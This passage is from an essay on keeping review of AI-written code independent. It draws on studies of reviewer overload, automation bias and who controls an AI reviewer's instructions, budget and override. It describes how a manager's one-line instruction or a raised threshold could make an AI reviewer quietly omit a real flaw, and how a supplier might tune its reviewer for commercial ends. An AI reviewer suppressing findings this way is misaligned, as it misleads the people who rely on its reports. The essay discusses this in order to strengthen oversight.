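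- **Stopping it.** An attacker who has corrupted a model may also have corrupted every check that uses that model. The means of stopping the system must therefore work from outside it. An automatic device can cut the system off, but a person has to set its limits.

The case for leaving the specification to people seems the most durable, because better models won't change whom the software is for. Responsibility depends on current law, as Ghanem admits, and naming someone on a form doesn't enable her to judge the code. He therefore insists that reviewers have the competence, information and time to review it, and the authority to act on what they find.

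He would still require a person's approval each time for some changes, mainly those where a mistake would do great harm or be hard to undo. Changes to the vaccine alarm should qualify, since reverting the code would not restore spoiled vaccine.

### How much can people review?

Reviewers are already short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The company measured this output in pull requests, proposed code changes that others can review before they join the main program. By April 2026 it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

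The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, about half of pull requests received only a silent approval from a person. An auditor can't tell whether a silent approval followed a careful reading or a five-second glance.

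The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses many defects. For example, developers would have no reason to reverse the change that silenced the vaccine alarm until the first power cut revealed the fault.

AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce people's work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Most thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. Yet those who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than others did, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it. Forty-seven percent said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more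 common since AI began helping to write code, while 19% said they had become less common.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden? (2026)* found that after software projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* found that people made fewer comments per thousand lines of code in public AI research projects, including on code with no sign of AI authorship. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention, although longer changes could also lower the rate.

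### Reading the AI's findings first

A tired reviewer may be tempted to start with the AI's report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount information that contradicts them. Ghanem argues that a person who reads a model's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of the model, whoever employs her.

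Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how starting from an automated review affects programmers who review code. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some developers started without an earlier review, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed was automatic.

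Developers who began with GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it pointed out. They reported a larger number of minor problems than developers who started without a review, but not of serious ones. They didn't save time, even with the complete list, because they had to understand and check each comment.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review (2026)* calls an AI review "counterproductive" as a starting point because of this result, which is too harsh given that the developers found no fewer serious problems. The danger is that developers will overlook what the AI missed. Looking only at the places on the AI's list does little harm if the list is complete, but if it isn't, a developer may never reach the line that stores missing readings as 0. GPT-4 is several generations old, so today's AI reviewers would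 probably miss fewer problems, but developers might then trust them more and search even less.

A clinic could measure the influence on its own reviewers with a method from *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a study of AI support in pathology. A person gives an estimate alone, sees the AI's estimate and then gives a final one:

**influence = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)**

Suppose a reviewer rates a fault's seriousness at 8 out of 10, sees that the AI rated it 2, and settles on 5. The influence is 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean she didn't move, and 1 would mean she adopted the AI's rating. Moving isn't necessarily a mistake, because the AI may have been right, so the study separately counts cases in which a person was right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's wrong prediction.

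The natural remedy is for reviewers to record their own findings before they see the AI's. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to commit to a judgement first. He acknowledges that it is still a hypothesis that this would make code reviewers miss the same faults as the model less often.

It would also take more time, which the company that He and colleagues studied did not have. The clinic could reserve full independent readings for risky changes like those to the alarm, and have people check a sample of the rest. Ghanem also suggests planting faults to see whether reviewers still catch them, and watching how often they overrule the AI. A reviewer who never overrules a tool known to make mistakes probably isn't checking its work.

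### Who controls and pays for an AI checker?

The people who control an AI reviewer may have salaries and careers to protect, even though the reviewer has neither. The developer's manager could add one sentence to the reviewer's instructions: "Ignore problems that cannot happen in normal use." The next report would omit the power cut but look as complete as the last one. A human checker given the same instruction might at least complain. The Shuttle's control board similarly restricted its checkers by deciding which functions they could investigate.

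Reporting thresholds can have the same effect. Suppose the reviewer gives each finding a confidence level, reports those above 50%, and rates the power-cut flaw at 70%. If the manager raises the threshold to 80% to reduce false alarms, that flaw also goes unreported. The change may be sensible, since false alarms waste time, but someone outside the project should approve it and read a sample of the findings it hides.

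Somebody must also be able to overrule the reviewer, because models sometimes object to correct code. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate, which blocks the change. A gate gives the reviewer real power only if the person who can overrule it isn't the one with the deadline. Whoever overrules the reviewer should record the reason each time, so that others can see whether that person overrules one finding a month or most of them.

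Suppliers usually charge for AI reviews by the amount of computation. If the money comes from the development budget, a manager who is short of funds can switch to a cheaper model or submit fewer changes for review. A separate budget would prevent this, as it would with a human checker.

A supplier that sells both the AI that writes code and the AI that reviews it has a conflict of interest, which could lead it to make the reviewer report too few faults or too many. Reporting many faults would make the supplier's coding agent look bad, but it would also lead to more paid repairs and repeat reviews. None of the experiments on AI reviewers tested whether a supplier had adjusted one for commercial reasons. A customer could check by planting the same faults in code from the supplier's agent and from a competitor's, then comparing how many of them the reviewer reports in each.

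A reviewer bought from another company may still run on a model related to the one that wrote the code. The version of Amazon Q in Zietsman's experiment ran on an Anthropic model, so a customer who bought it to check Claude's code would have been using a related model. Customers should ask which model a product uses and require the supplier to give notice before changing it.

### Two pipelines compared

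Suppose the clinic has to choose between two ways of checking changes to the vaccine alarm.

In the **mixed-model pipeline**, one company's model writes the code and another company's model reviews it. The development manager writes the instructions for the reviewing model, pays for it from the project's budget and can overrule it. The reviewing model receives the first model's tests and explanation along with the code.

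In the **separate-control pipeline**, the same model writes and reviews the code. The clinic's safety officer controls the reviewer's instructions, pays for the reviewer from her own budget and is the only person who can overrule it. The reviewer starts in a new context with the code and the nurse's scenarios, and an ordinary program runs those scenarios on every change.

| | Mixed-model pipeline | Separate-control pipeline |
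|---|---|---|
| Technical independence | Weak: the reviewer starts from the author's tests and explanation | Partial: the nurse supplies the expected results, but author and reviewer are the same model |
| Managerial independence | None | Full |
| Financial independence | None | Full |
| Context | Partly shared | Separate |
| Model | Different | Same |

For the vaccine alarm, the separate-control pipeline seems better, because the nurse's scenario about power cuts gives the right answer whatever either model assumes, and the development manager can't remove it. A buyer who asked only whether a different model had reviewed the code would choose the mixed-model pipeline instead. That pipeline might still do better on a programming slip that no scenario covers, since the second model may not share the blind spot of the model that wrote the code.

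Each pipeline could borrow from the other. The safety officer could switch to another company's reviewer in an afternoon, if that reviewer was at least as capable. Fixing the mixed-model pipeline would be much harder in the middle of a project, because it would mean taking power and money away from the development manager.

### Outside evaluators of AI developers

The same tests apply to the outside bodies that check AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR uses its own people, but they can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.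 Anthropic lists economic independence among its conditions for evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Yet it will pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in early December that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Companies that hire their own auditors are in much the same position as the Gujarat factories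 before the reform. State law could change this. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Anyone who relies on these bills or on Illinois's SB 315 should first check whether they have become law and in what form, then check who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can keep the findings from the public.
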